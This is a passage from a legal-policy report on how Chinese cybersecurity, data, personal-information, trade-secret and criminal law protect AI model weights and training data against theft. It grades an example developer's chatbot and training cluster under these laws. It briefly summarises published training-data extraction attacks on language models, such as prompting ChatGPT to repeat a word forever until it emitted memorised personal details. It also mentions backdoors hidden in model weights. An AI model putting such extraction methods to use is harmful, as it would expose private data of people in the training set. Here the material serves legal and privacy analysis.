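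The operator then estimates who would suffer, and how badly, if somebody compromised the information in the system. It makes a second estimate for a failure of the service, and the higher result sets the grade. A translator's note by CSET describes the five levels in terms of harm, which gives this grid:

| Who or what suffers | Harm | Severe harm | Exceptionally severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals and organisations, including the operator | 1 | 2 | 2 |
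| Social order and the public interest | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| National security | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The first row matters most for a developer. A theft that bankrupts the company counts as exceptionally severe harm to an organisation, but that still leads only to level 2. To reach level 3, somebody has to argue that the theft would also seriously harm the public or do some harm to national security. A model's commercial value, the developer's main reason for guarding it, cannot raise the grade above level 2.

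From level 2 upwards, outside experts review the proposed grade, and the operator files the system with the police at city level or above. The 2007 measures give the operator 30 days to file. The police can reject a grade that looks too low. A level 1 system needs no filing, so the police may never learn of it.

After that, the operator implements the controls for its level and has a recognised assessment body test them. The 2007 measures require an assessment at least once a year at level 3 and every six months at level 4, but set no interval for level 2. The police can also carry out inspections, and the Ministry of Public Security has drafted new measures that would let city-level police run penetration tests (simulated attacks) on networks outside critical infrastructure after giving notice. Such a test could not reach an isolated cluster from outside, but the draft also allows on-site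 inspections.

### What level 3 requires

GB/T 22239-2019 has several hundred requirements at level 3. These are the ones that help most against the theft of weights and code, with the position at level 2 for comparison:

| Area | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Login | At least two methods of authentication, one of them cryptographic | A password is enough |
| Access control | Permissions for each user or process, down to single files; security labels on important resources | Separate accounts and minimum privileges for administrators, but no file-level rule |
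| Audit | Logs of every user's important actions, with separate analysis of remote access | Logs of every user's important actions |
| Boundary protection | Traffic only through controlled points; checks for unauthorised devices and outside connections | Traffic only through controlled points |
| Intrusion detection | Detection and blocking of attacks from outside and inside | Monitoring for attacks at key points |
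| Data confidentiality | Cryptographic protection of important data in storage and in transit | No separate requirement |
| Personnel | Background checks, confidentiality agreements, and a promise of secrecy before an employee leaves | Background checks, and removal of access on departure |
| Code repository | Approval of every change and release, with strict version control | No such rule |

A training cluster with all the level 3 controls would be fairly hard to steal from. An intruder with a stolen password would still need a second credential, and a copied disk would be unreadable without the encryption key. An employee who plugged in an unapproved device might set off an alarm. These controls and the duty in Article 23 are the most concrete protection that general cybersecurity law gives to weights.

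The controls still depend on how the company applies them. The confidentiality clause covers "important business data" among other kinds, and the company makes the first decision on whether its checkpoints qualify. Encryption in storage doesn't protect weights while chips are using them, because ordinary chips need them unencrypted. The standard also doesn't limit how many employees may read the weights. If 300 researchers need the latest checkpoint for their work, a compliant access policy can let all of them open it, and the company may learn only afterwards, from the logs, that one of them copied it.

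GB/T 22239-2019 has extra requirements for cloud computing, mobile devices, the internet of things and industrial control systems, but none for AI. The cloud requirements help a little, because they bar a provider from hosting a customer's system on a platform with a lower grade than that system.

Two drafts come close to being an AI extension of the Scheme. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) describes a July 2026 draft in which TC260's secretariat set out steps for grading AI applications, not training clusters, by security. An older draft, described in Akin Gump's *Information Security Technology AI Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023), is closer to the hardware and offered guidance on designing AI computing platforms and using their security modules. It is classed as a recommended standard and does not add a set of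 controls to each level of the Scheme.

Ma Jun (2026), in *生成式AI加速演进，新挑战怎么防*, reports that experts at a January 2026 conference on the Scheme discussed the risks of generative AI, including contaminated data, model defects and intellectual property. Wu Jiangxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said there that regulators first needed to know how to measure AI security. It is unclear whether the police are preparing an extension of their own.

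### When the cluster is critical infrastructure

Critical information infrastructure consists of networks whose failure, damage or data leakage could severely endanger national security, the economy, people's livelihoods or the public interest. Article 33 gives a non-exhaustive list of sectors that includes telecommunications and information services, energy, transport, water, finance, public services and e-government, but does not mention AI laboratories.

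Under State Council regulations of 2021, the department in charge of each sector, rather than the operator, decides what counts as critical information infrastructure. The department writes the criteria, identifies the infrastructure and notifies the operator. It considers how important the network is to the sector's core business, how much harm would result if it were damaged or leaked data, and how far the effects would spread to other sectors.

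A cloud provider that hosts banks or government systems is more likely to be designated than a laboratory. But designation applies to particular facilities and systems, so a developer that rents machines from such a provider cannot assume that its own cluster is covered. The laboratory itself might qualify if public services came to depend on its model, or if officials concluded that a leak of the weights would severely endanger national security. The second is the right reason to protect weights, and Article 33 leaves room for it by mentioning "data leakage".

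Designation adds several duties, and the ones most useful against theft concern people. Article 36 requires a dedicated security body, background checks on its head and on others in key posts, regular training, and emergency drills. Operators must sign secrecy agreements with suppliers (Article 38) and test their networks at least once a year (Article 40). Article 37 requires a government review of any purchase of network products or services that may affect national security. Article 39 requires operators to store important data and personal information in mainland China, which limits where copies can go but doesn't protect them from theft.

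These duties are in addition to those under the Scheme. The Ministry of Public Security covered both in guidance for ministries and centrally owned companies, which appears in English as DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020).

The magazine article *完善大语言模型治理体系 守护数智时代网络安全* (2025) warns operators of critical infrastructure about hidden backdoors in the weights of models they obtain from others, which could provide a way into the infrastructure. It does not discuss the theft of weights.

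### Would a theft have to be reported?

Article 27 requires operators to have an emergency plan, respond to incidents at once and report them "in accordance with regulations". The CAC's incident reporting measures, in force since 1 November 2025, supply the details. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), the measures create no new substantive obligations.

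The measures divide incidents into four levels, and operators must report the upper three. CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* gives these deadlines, counted from the moment the operator becomes aware of the incident:

- one hour if the incident affects critical information infrastructure
- two hours for bodies under central government agencies
- four hours for everyone else, including most AI companies, who report to the provincial office of the CAC.

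If the cause and impact are still unknown, the first report can be limited to basic facts. The rest is due within 24 hours according to CBL Translations and within 72 hours according to Inside Privacy. A full analysis is due within 30 days after the incident ends.

An annex sets the thresholds. Any one of the following is normally enough:

| Level | People whose personal information leaks | Direct economic loss | Theft of important data |
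|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively major | 1 million | 5 million yuan | Relatively serious threat to national security and social stability |
| Major | 10 million | 20 million yuan | Serious threat |
| Especially major | 100 million | 100 million yuan | Particularly serious threat |

The annex also has criteria for outages and the spread of illegal content, and a general clause for other serious threats to national security, social order, the economy or the public interest.

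This scheme is poorly suited to a theft of weights alone. Such a theft exposes no personal information in the ordinary sense, and it meets the data criterion only if the weights are important data and the theft also threatens national security and social stability. The remaining criterion is economic loss, and the result depends on how the authorities count it. The successor model in the example needed about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and costs $2 an hour, the training run cost about $19 million, or 130 million yuan. If the authorities count that cost as the loss, the theft is an especially major incident, but the company still has its own copy and can go on using it. If they count only the cost of the investigation and repairs as direct loss, the total may fall below 5 million yuan and the theft may need no report. Sales lost to a rival who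 uses the stolen model look like indirect loss.

It is also unclear whether the definition of an incident covers model theft. According to DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025), the definition covers events that harm networks, systems or data and "result in negative impacts on the nation, society, and economy". The CAC used the same definition when it explained the measures to journalists. A company could describe the theft of an unreleased model as a private loss, but that argument weakens as models become more important to the economy and more useful to attackers.

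The text of the measures does not automatically require a report when only weights are stolen. The theft of a leading model's weights would probably still lead to one, because officials could use the general clause and a company that stayed silent would be taking a large risk. The measures let the authorities reduce or waive penalties for an operator that took proper precautions and reported as required, and they provide for heavier ones if a late or false report causes significant harm. They also require operators to report possible crimes to the police immediately, but this requirement comes at the end of the section on reportable incidents, so it isn't clear whether it applies to smaller incidents.

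The industry ministry's emergency plan for data incidents in industry and information technology defines an incident more broadly. Illegally acquiring data counts if it harms an organisation's lawful rights, even without wider damage. Stealing a developer's weights easily fits that definition, provided that the developer belongs to the sector and the weights count as data under the plan.

### The fines

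Article 61 sets the fines for breaches of Articles 23 and 27 and of the main duties for critical infrastructure. All amounts are in yuan:

| Situation | Ordinary operator | Critical infrastructure operator | Responsible individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach without harm | Warning; optional fine of 10,000–50,000 | Warning; optional fine of 50,000–100,000 | None |
| Refusal to correct, or harm to cybersecurity | 50,000–500,000 | 100,000–1 million | 10,000–100,000 |
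| Severe consequences, such as a large-scale data leak | 500,000–2 million | 500,000–2 million | 50,000–200,000 |
| Exceptionally severe consequences | 2–10 million | 2–10 million | 200,000–1 million |

An authority can therefore fine a developer for poor security before anyone steals anything, but only up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000). It must also order the developer to correct the violation, and a developer that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.

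The article applies its fines for severe and exceptionally severe consequences, the latter up to 10 million yuan, to the acts in "the preceding two paragraphs", the first of which covers ordinary operators. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) instead gives 2 million yuan as the maximum for ordinary operators and treats the fines of up to 10 million yuan as applying only to critical infrastructure. The article's example of exceptionally severe consequences, the loss of critical infrastructure's primary functions, suggests that ordinary companies will rarely be fined more than 2 million yuan.

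It is also uncertain whether 4.4 terabytes of weights would count as a "large-scale data leakage", because the law does not define scale. The file is enormous by volume, but it is a single file and contains no list of people. Before the amendment, the Beijing police used a penalty scale that depended on the kind of data. A company whose refusal to perform its security duties led to the theft of network data faced a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. The higher range, up to 100,000 yuan, was for cases such as the theft of state secrets or important national data. The amounts are out of date, but if officers still rank cases this way, stolen weights will bring a heavy fine only if they fall into a protected class.

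Even a fine of 2 million yuan is only about 1.5 percent of the estimated cost of the successor's training run. The company's own loss from a theft is a much stronger reason to spend on security than the fine.

### Grading the chatbot and the training cluster

Suppose the example company's chatbot has 20 million users. An intruder could publish millions of private conversations or make it produce forbidden content on a large scale. Either would severely harm social order or the public interest, so level 3 is the natural grade. The company files the service with the police, applies the level 3 controls and has an assessor test it each year. These controls also help protect the chatbot's weights, because the inference servers are part of the graded system.

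The isolated training cluster has no outside users, so a failure would stop only the company's research. If someone stole the successor model from it, the most obvious victim would again be the company. Both estimates of harm put the cluster at level 2, even if the theft would ruin the business.

The case for level 3 depends on what the thief might do with the model. A capable model without safeguards could help with fraud or with attacks on other networks, and an expert reviewer might accept that this would severely harm the public. The reviewer might also see some harm to national security if a foreign state took the model. But the company proposes the grade, and it has reasons to propose a lower one, because level 3 requires more equipment and an assessment every year, and it slows researchers' work. The successor's dangerous abilities may also be unknown while it is still in training.

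At level 2, the company can control access to the cluster with passwords alone, leave checkpoints unencrypted and skip checks for unauthorised devices on the network. The law would then require stronger security for the company's old model than for its new, more capable one. Isolating the cluster partly makes up for this, because an outside intruder has to find a way in first, but it does little to stop an employee with a valid password and an external hard drive.

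Where the company draws each system's boundary can matter as much as the grade. It could draw the chatbot's boundary around the website, the user database and the inference servers. Suppose it also has a storage server with backups of every checkpoint, and a test server where staff try out the successor. Neither serves the public or takes part in training, so the company might assign the storage server to its office network at level 2 and leave the test server out of its inventory. The same 4.4 terabytes would then be on the training cluster and the office network, both at level 2, and on a machine with no grade. A thief would need only the copy that is easiest to steal, and an assessor who tests the chatbot at level 3 would find nothing wrong.

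Article 23 still covers the ungraded server, because every operator has a duty to prevent the theft of network data. After a theft, the police could ask why the company left the server out of its filing, but before one, reviewers mostly see the systems that the company shows them. GB/T 22240-2020 allows an operator to grade data resources separately, so the company could grade the weights themselves and apply the same controls wherever it keeps a copy, though neither the law nor the standard requires this.

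## Applying data security and personal-data law to weights, code and training data

The duties in the Data Security Law apply to data rather than to networks, so they cover every copy of a checkpoint, whichever server or drive holds it. The law took effect in September 2021, and NPC Observer's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* lists that version as the current text. The Personal Information Protection Law followed two months later. The State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since 1 January 2025, add detail to both laws.

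### Whether a model is "data"

Article 3 of the Data Security Law defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form", in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021). This is wider than the Cybersecurity Law's definition of network data because it also covers a printout of source code or a disconnected drive. Article 27, which makes no exception for research, requires anyone who handles data to run a security management system for the whole workflow, train staff, and take technical and "other necessary measures". The official English version, the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), also bases these duties on the Multi-Level Protection Scheme when the work takes place on a network, so the training cluster's grade under that scheme affects them.

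The plain wording covers "any" record in electronic form, which leaves little room to exclude a checkpoint. The regulations support this reading by defining network data as electronic data "processed and generated" through networks. Processing includes storage and use, so arguing that nobody "collects" weights is now unlikely to help a developer much.

Source code fairly clearly counts as data, and weights very probably do too, because official guidance on classifying data, discussed below, gives source code and important parameters as examples. However, no statute or State Council regulation expressly includes weights. The objection that weights are part of a program can be raised here too, and no single number in the file records a fact. Chinese texts on AI also tend to separate models from data. For example, the national standard for generative AI lists them as different items to back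 up.

If they do count, Article 9 of the regulations is more specific than either law about what the developer must do. Handlers must protect network data from leaks and unlawful acquisition with technical measures such as encryption, backup, access control and security authentication. The Cybersecurity Law's encryption clause may apply only to important data, but Article 9 covers all network data. A company that left its checkpoints unencrypted would have to explain why, though it could still read the four measures as options to choose from, and the article doesn't specify how strong any of them must be.

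The duty falls on whoever decides the purpose and method of the processing. On a rented cluster, this is normally the developer, even though the cloud provider owns the machines.

The penalties for breaching Article 9 are set out in the laws. Under Article 45 of the Data Security Law, an authority can fine a company 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for poor security before any harm occurs, and individuals up to 100,000 yuan. The company maximum is ten times what the Cybersecurity Law allows at that stage. If the company refuses to correct the problem or causes a large-scale leak, the fine rises to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan, and the authority can suspend the business or revoke its licence. If one act breaks several provisions, the penalty law applies the higher fine.

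### How data becomes important or core

The Data Security Law protects two classes of data more strictly than ordinary data. Important data is data whose leakage, alteration or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety. Core data is a narrower class tied to national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's livelihoods and major public interests.

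TC260's recommended standard GB/T 43697-2024 turns these definitions into a grading method. Any direct harm to national security makes data important, and severe harm makes it core. Harm to the economy, social order or the public interest must be severe to make data important and exceptionally severe to make it core. If the harm affects only an organisation or individuals, the data stays in the general class, however great the harm. A note to the definition adds that data affecting only the organisation itself is generally not important data. A developer's commercial loss therefore does not make data important, much as it cannot raise a network above level 2 under the Scheme.

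Annex G lists the factors that can make data important, and four could apply to a frontier model:

- **Technology and competitiveness.** This factor covers data that bears on China's scientific strength or international competitiveness, or that concerns export-controlled items. The examples include source code, technical plans, important parameters and experimental data.
- **Industry.** The trade secrets of key enterprises qualify if they relate to industrial competitiveness.
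- **Attack tools.** Undisclosed attack methods and ways of making attack tools qualify if someone could use them against important targets. A model that writes working exploits comes close to this.
- **AI security.** A residual clause covers other data that may affect the security of various fields, including AI.

The first factor looks the most promising, but its examples are ambiguous. *Guidelines on data classification and important data identification adopted*, by the law firm Linklaters (2024), takes the source code and parameters to be those of export-controlled items. On that reading, an uncontrolled model could qualify only under the general wording about scientific strength. "Parameters" may also mean engineering values, such as process temperature, rather than neural network weights. Linklaters found that AI security was absent from a draft leaked in March 2023, so the drafters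 added it deliberately, but they gave no example of what it covers.

A company could also argue that stolen weights do not "directly" cause harm, because they do nothing until somebody runs them. This defence is weak because the regulations include unlawful use among the events that can cause the harm.

### Who draws up the catalogues, and what they list

The standard only guides the classification. Under Article 21 of the Data Security Law, a national coordination mechanism directs the work on catalogues of important data, and each region and department draws up its own catalogue. Under Article 29 of the regulations, a company identifies and declares the data it thinks may be important. If the region or department confirms that the data is important, it must tell the company or publish the result.

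Shanghai's measures on data exports describe much the same process at city level. The local internet office, the data bureau and sector regulators organise companies to classify their data, compile a catalogue and file it with the national mechanism's office. The authorities may notify a company privately, so a developer could already have such a notice for its weights without outsiders knowing.

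The 2025 edition of Beijing's data export list comes closest to an answer. It specifies the data that companies in the city's free-trade and service-sector zones must submit for a government security assessment before sending it abroad. The AI section classes "high-value sensitive data" as important data if it comes from research and development and relates to the industry's competitiveness. Its examples are the source code of AI algorithms, key component data, control programs, test data and *jichu moxing shuju*, which means "foundation model data" or "base model data".

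That last term could mean the weights or the data used to build the model. The section's own notes support the second, narrower meaning. They limit the term to exports of training data, which they define as personal information and important data in the input samples used for machine learning. But source code is not an input sample, so the examples and the notes are not fully consistent. A regulator who wanted to include weights would have some textual support, and a company could cite the notes in response.

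The list is clearer for self-driving cars, where it includes algorithm files, source code and "algorithm parameters" if they affect national technological strength, international competitiveness or the industry's safety. A driving model's parameters are effectively its weights. If officials treat those as important data, it would be hard to justify a position that the weights of a leading language model could never qualify.

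Beijing's measures for managing the list include a broader set of reference rules for identifying important data. Under AI services, the rules cover training data, algorithm source code, key components and control programs that may affect national security and the public interest. They do not mention weights by name. Sector regulators' standards take priority, so the city's rules apply only where those standards don't.

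Beijing's list reflects more than local opinion, because the national coordination mechanism approved the first edition, according to the Beijing Municipal Commerce Bureau's explanation (2024). That edition already covered AI, one of five industries that National Law Review described. But the list regulates data exports and does not require a company to protect its source code within China. The domestic duties follow only if the authorities treat the same data as important for all purposes, which seems likely because Beijing builds the list from its work on identifying important data.

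### What classification adds

A company that holds important data must do considerably more under the network data regulations:

- **A responsible manager.** A member of senior management with relevant expertise must head data security, with the right to report directly to the authorities. A dedicated body must monitor risks, hold drills and train staff.
- **Vetting.** For types and volumes of data that regulators specify, the company must check the backgrounds of the head and of staff in key posts. It can ask the police or state security for help.
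- **Checks before sharing.** Before passing the data to another company or having one process it, the company must assess the recipient's honesty and security and whether the contract can hold it to its duties.
- **An annual report.** The company must assess its risks every year and send the result to the provincial authorities or above, with any incidents and an account of how well its encryption, access control and authentication work.
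- **Mergers and bankruptcy.** If a reorganisation could endanger the data, the company must report who will receive it and what will happen to it.
- **Exports.** The data needs a CAC security assessment before it leaves mainland China.

The annual report would probably do the most to protect weights. Under the filing system for chatbots, officials mainly see evidence about content. A developer whose weights were classified would have to tell an authority every year how it protects its checkpoints, and that authority could order it to make improvements or to stop handling the data. The report can use results from the Scheme's assessments where the two overlap.

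Still, none of these duties sets a technical minimum, so a company could accurately report weak controls and wait to see whether anyone objected. Fines for breaking the rules on managers, vetting, sharing and reorganisation are 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 2 million yuan in serious cases.

The regulations refer to separate state provisions for core data. Under the Data Security Law, violating the core data system in a way that endangers national security carries a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan. To classify weights as core data, officials would have to conclude that their theft would severely harm national security or do exceptional harm to the economy or the public. That conclusion is conceivable for the country's most capable model but unlikely for most others.

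Training a model on important data does not automatically make its weights important data, because the test is the harm the weights themselves could do. Proposed export controls on models trained on important or core data would instead depend directly on the training data.

### Training data under the network data regulations

Article 19, the regulations' only article on generative AI, requires handlers that provide generative AI services to strengthen the security of training data and "training data processing activities", and to take effective measures against data security risks. Because the duty extends to work done on the data, such as filtering and labelling, it covers part of the training pipeline, but not the resulting model.

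Article 19 applies to companies that provide a service, but it does not limit their duty to the data behind that service. The example company runs a chatbot, so the article, read literally, also covers the 40 trillion tokens the company collected for the unreleased successor. Article 19 does not apply to a laboratory that provides no service, but the laboratory must still comply with Article 9. The authorities can fine a provider up to 1 million yuan and suspend its business if it refuses to correct a breach of Article 19 or if the breach is serious.

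Articles 18 and 24 also affect how developers gather data. Under Article 18, anyone using automated tools to collect data must assess the effect on the sites concerned and may not break into or disrupt them. Under Article 24, a company must delete or anonymise personal information that such tools inevitably collect without need or consent. If that is technically difficult, the company may only store and protect the information.

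TC260's standard on training data, GB/T 45652-2025, divides the handling of pre-training data into collection, preprocessing and use, and has a separate chapter on fine-tuning data. According to CSET's introduction to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the main generative AI standard, the final version includes procedures for keeping personal information out of training data unless the developer has permission. These procedures reduce how much personal information a thief could get from a stolen dataset and how much a model can memorise.

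### Personal information in the laboratory

The Personal Information Protection Law covers information about identified or identifiable people and excludes anonymised information. Anonymisation must be irreversible, so if a developer replaces names with codes but keeps the key, the dataset remains personal information.

Records of user conversations are the clearest example of personal information held by an AI laboratory. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and the company can usually link each conversation to an account. Training sets also contain personal information, such as names and telephone numbers from web pages. The law still covers personal information on public web pages, although it allows reasonable use of what people have lawfully made public.

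Article 51 requires security measures that fit the type of information and the risk to the people concerned. They include internal rules, encryption, de-identification, limits on staff permissions, training and emergency plans. Convergence Analysis described China's privacy laws as mandating the encryption of personal data. The wording is slightly looser, since it requires "corresponding" measures, but a company would struggle to justify storing millions of private conversations unencrypted.

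If personal information has been or may be leaked, altered or lost, Article 57 requires the company to act at once and notify the authority and the people affected. The notice must cover the kind of information, the cause, the possible harm, the remedies and a contact. The duty applies no matter how few people are affected. The company need not notify individuals if its measures effectively prevent harm, but the authority can still order it to do so.

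Penalties are much heavier for personal data than for other data. A company that refuses to correct a breach faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the maximum is 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. If people sue for damages, the company must prove that it was not at fault.

Under Article 28 of the network data regulations, a company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people must also appoint a security head and follow the rules on reorganisation, as if it held important data. The example company's chatbot has 20 million users, so the company is above that threshold. In Beijing's zones, the reference rules would class personal information on that scale as important data. The users' chats would then be subject to the stricter rules, while the model might still be ordinary data.

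Personal-data law protects information about people, and much of what a developer wants to keep secret isn't about anyone in particular. A description of a model's architecture contains no personal information. Neither does training code, apart from an occasional engineer's name or a password in a comment. Weights are numbers, and the law would not apply to them if models did not sometimes reproduce their training data.

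### When a model remembers its training text

Training adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The weights retain only general patterns from most text, but they can store a passage that appears many times in the data, or is very distinctive, closely enough for the model to repeat it word for word. Researchers call this memorisation. To extract such text, they prompt the model with the start of a passage, or with something that makes it produce long, unfocused output, and compare the output with known training data.

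*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the privacy risk. The researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while, it produced other text instead, some of it copied from its training data. With about $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. Of the outputs they tested for personal details, 16.9 percent contained memorised ones, such as email addresses and telephone numbers.

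Someone who holds the weights can go further, because no provider limits the number of queries and the model's exact probabilities are visible. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) gave published models 50 tokens of a book and used those probabilities to calculate how likely each model was to produce exactly the next 50. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the chance was at least one in two for about 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book, though the model had memorised little of most books. The study was about copyright, but the same method would work on a leaked medical record that had been copied across the web.

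A model's weights cannot store all of its training text. At roughly four bytes per token, the successor's training text is about 160 terabytes, or about 36 times the size of its weights. Any personal information that remains in the weights is a small and unpredictable part of what the text contained.

That part arguably makes the weights personal information, because the legal test is whether a record relates to an identifiable person, however hard the record is to read. An encrypted list of patients, for example, is still personal information. If a known prompt reliably produces somebody's telephone number, the weights contain that number in some form, and the developer would struggle to claim that it has been irreversibly anonymised.

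The counterargument is that nobody can point to the weights that hold the number, and a model also generates plausible but false numbers, so an outsider may not know which are real. If the weights counted as personal information, the right to deletion would also apply to a finished model, from which a developer cannot cleanly remove one person's data. If the information had been scraped from the web without consent, Article 24 of the regulations could require the company to stop using it except for storage. Applying that rule to the whole file would mean switching off the model, and an authority is unlikely to want this result for every chatbot in China.

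A narrower position seems more workable, in which weights count as personal information only to the extent that someone can extract real details from them with reasonable effort. European regulators have disagreed on whether models store personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that language models do not, but the European Data Protection Board concluded later that year that some models do and that each needs its own assessment.

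Neither the Personal Information Protection Law nor the network data regulations address whether model weights can count as personal information. Beijing's export list classifies "foundation model data" as important data and counts people only in audio, images and text. This weakly suggests that its drafters saw models as industrial assets, but they may not have considered that models can memorise personal data.

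### Five assets of the example company

The table assumes that weights count as data and that no authority has told the company that its code or weights are important data.

| Asset | Law that applies | Measures required | What triggers notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Personal Information Protection Law; network data regulations, with extra duties above 10 million people | Encryption, de-identification, limited staff permissions, a senior security head | Any actual or possible leak, alteration or loss: tell the authority and normally the users |
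| Raw training data | Data Security Law; network data regulations; personal-data law for the people in it | Encryption, access control, secure processing; deletion or anonymisation of improperly collected personal information | As for chat logs, if personal information is involved |
| Cleaned training data | The same, but personal-data law only if people remain identifiable | Encryption, backup, access control, authentication | As for chat logs if people remain identifiable, otherwise as for source code |
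| Source code | Data Security Law; network data regulations | Encryption, backup, access control, authentication | An incident that meets the reporting thresholds, harms other people or companies, or points to a crime |
| Weights | As for source code; personal-data law possibly, if someone can extract real personal details | As for source code | As for source code; perhaps as for chat logs if personal details are extractable |

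Article 11 of the network data regulations governs when a company must give notice of an incident involving source code or weights. The company must report a data incident to the authorities "in accordance with regulations", which means the thresholds in the CAC's incident reporting measures apply. It must separately inform anyone whose lawful rights the incident has harmed. If the company loses only its own weights, there may be no harmed party to inform, but it would have to inform a bank that had paid for a version trained on the bank's documents.

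Article 11 also requires the company to report to the police or state security if it finds signs of a crime while handling the incident, regardless of the size of the loss. A police report is therefore the most likely legal consequence of a theft of weights, even if the theft is too small or too private to count under the CAC's measures.

If the thief also copied the training data, the company could not write to most of the people named in the 40 trillion tokens of web text, because they have no account with it. Article 11 permits notice by public announcement, but an announcement about the stolen data could also reveal the theft of an unreleased model.

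## What the law does after a theft: trade secrets, computer crime and national security

The network and data laws impose duties on the developer, while trade-secret law and most of the criminal law deal with the person who takes the model. These latter laws can send a thief to prison or make a rival pay damages, but they do not require the owner to guard anything. A developer that leaves its weights on an unprotected server does not break trade-secret law. Its carelessness matters only after a theft, when it asks a court or regulator for help and has to show that it tried to keep the model secret.

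### Three conditions for a trade secret

The main statute is the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. The legislature revised it in June 2025 with effect from 15 October, as reported in National Law Review's *China’s National People’s Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). A guide for biomedical companies from the Shenzhen city government (深圳市政府) quotes the definition in Article 10 of the revised law. A trade secret is commercial information that:

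- the public does not know
- has commercial value
- its holder protects with "corresponding" confidentiality measures.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *商业秘密保护规定* (2026), or Trade Secret Protection Rules, explain each condition. They took effect on 1 June 2026 and replace provisions from 1995. China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026) notes that they rank as ministry rules.

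Article 5 of the rules lists data, algorithms, computer programs and code among the technical information that can be a trade secret. It does not mention weights, but they easily count as data. An unreleased model should also meet the first two conditions, because people in the field cannot readily obtain it and Article 7 treats information as valuable if it cuts costs or shortens research. Article 7 also covers interim results and failed experiments, so an early checkpoint or an abandoned training run can qualify.

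Training methods are harder to classify because many of them combine published techniques. In a case about a process for purifying a protein, the Supreme People's Court held that a complete technical solution can be secret even if some of its parts are public, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025). By the same reasoning, a training recipe with tested settings could be a secret even if every technique in it has appeared in a paper. However, under Article 15 of the rules, former employees may generally use the knowledge, skills and industry experience they gained at work, which include much of what a researcher knows about training models.

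### Confidentiality measures are a condition of relief

Article 9 of the rules requires measures that are reasonable given the nature and commercial value of the secret and the medium that holds it. Examples include confidentiality agreements, staff training, graded permissions, activity logs, encryption, limits on copying, and a requirement that departing employees return or destroy what they hold. A developer that did all of this would be fairly well protected against insiders.

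But these measures are voluntary for the developer. Under Article 4, the authorities only "encourage" companies to set up a protection system, and the rules do not penalize owners for weak security. By the four-part test, the rules cover the right assets and describe useful measures but do not require owners to take them, so they are more useful as a checklist. The Shanghai market regulator's *人工智能行业企业商业秘密保护指南* (2024), a trade-secret guide for AI companies, covers similar measures, including staff management and technical protection, and is also only guidance.

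The condition does give a developer a reason to take some precautions, though not necessarily strong ones. Article 9 lists its examples as separate ways to meet the condition, so a company could argue that a signed confidentiality agreement is enough. The defendant would answer that a file that cost 130 million yuan to produce needs more protection than that. A court could agree, since the measures must suit the value of the information. Even so, a company might satisfy a judge with agreements, passwords and a written policy that would not have stopped a determined insider.

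If the three conditions are met, the owner can sue for an injunction and damages, which courts can multiply up to five times for malicious and serious infringement. The owner can also complain to the market regulator, which can fine the infringer 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million in serious cases, and order it to stop using the secret and return or destroy copies. The regulator cannot award damages, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026).

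Article 20 makes infringement easier to prove. If a suspect had the means to obtain the secret and uses substantially the same information, the regulator can find an infringement unless there is evidence of a lawful source. Article 14 extends liability to individuals and to companies that knew, or should have known, that someone else had improperly taken the secret. A rival that hired the thief and received the weights would therefore have to explain where it thought they came from.

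Damages can be large. In another case that China IP Law Update translates, employees of a compressor manufacturer secretly set up a competitor and used their employer's design software and its accompanying data. The Supreme People's Court raised the award from 25 million to about 166 million yuan, reasoning that the software and data corresponded uniquely to each other and that neither could be used alone. A developer could make a similar argument about model weights and the code that runs them.

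An owner loses trade-secret protection for data by publishing it. A company had collected 1,505 hours of recorded Mandarin for training speech models and put 200 hours online. When another company redistributed the published recordings, the Beijing Internet Court held that they were no longer secret. It still awarded 100,000 yuan plus costs, because the defendant had competed unfairly by ignoring the open-source licence. An appeal court upheld the ruling, according to *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from the Beijing Party committee's office for law-based governance. Developers who publish their model weights probably cannot claim that anyone stole them either, but they may be able to take legal action against a company that breaches the licence.

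### The crimes that could apply

Four provisions of the Criminal Law are the most relevant to stolen or damaged models:

| Article | Conduct | Prison term | Aggravated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 219 | Infringing a trade secret in serious circumstances | Up to 3 years | 3 to 10 years |
| 219-1 | Stealing, spying out, buying or unlawfully supplying a trade secret for anyone abroad | Up to 5 years | 5 years or more |
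| 285 | Taking data from a computer system by intrusion or other technical means, in serious circumstances | Up to 3 years | 3 to 7 years |
| 286 | Deleting, altering or disrupting a system's functions, data or programs, with serious consequences | Up to 5 years | 5 years or more |

Stealing a trade secret is normally a crime under Article 219 if it causes a loss of at least 300,000 yuan. If the thief has not yet used or disclosed the secret, judges can measure the loss by what a reasonable licence would have cost, so the owner does not have to wait for a rival product to appear. Article 219-1, which covers theft for a foreign company or government, has no loss threshold, so stealing a model for one of them is a crime even if the owner cannot show lost sales.

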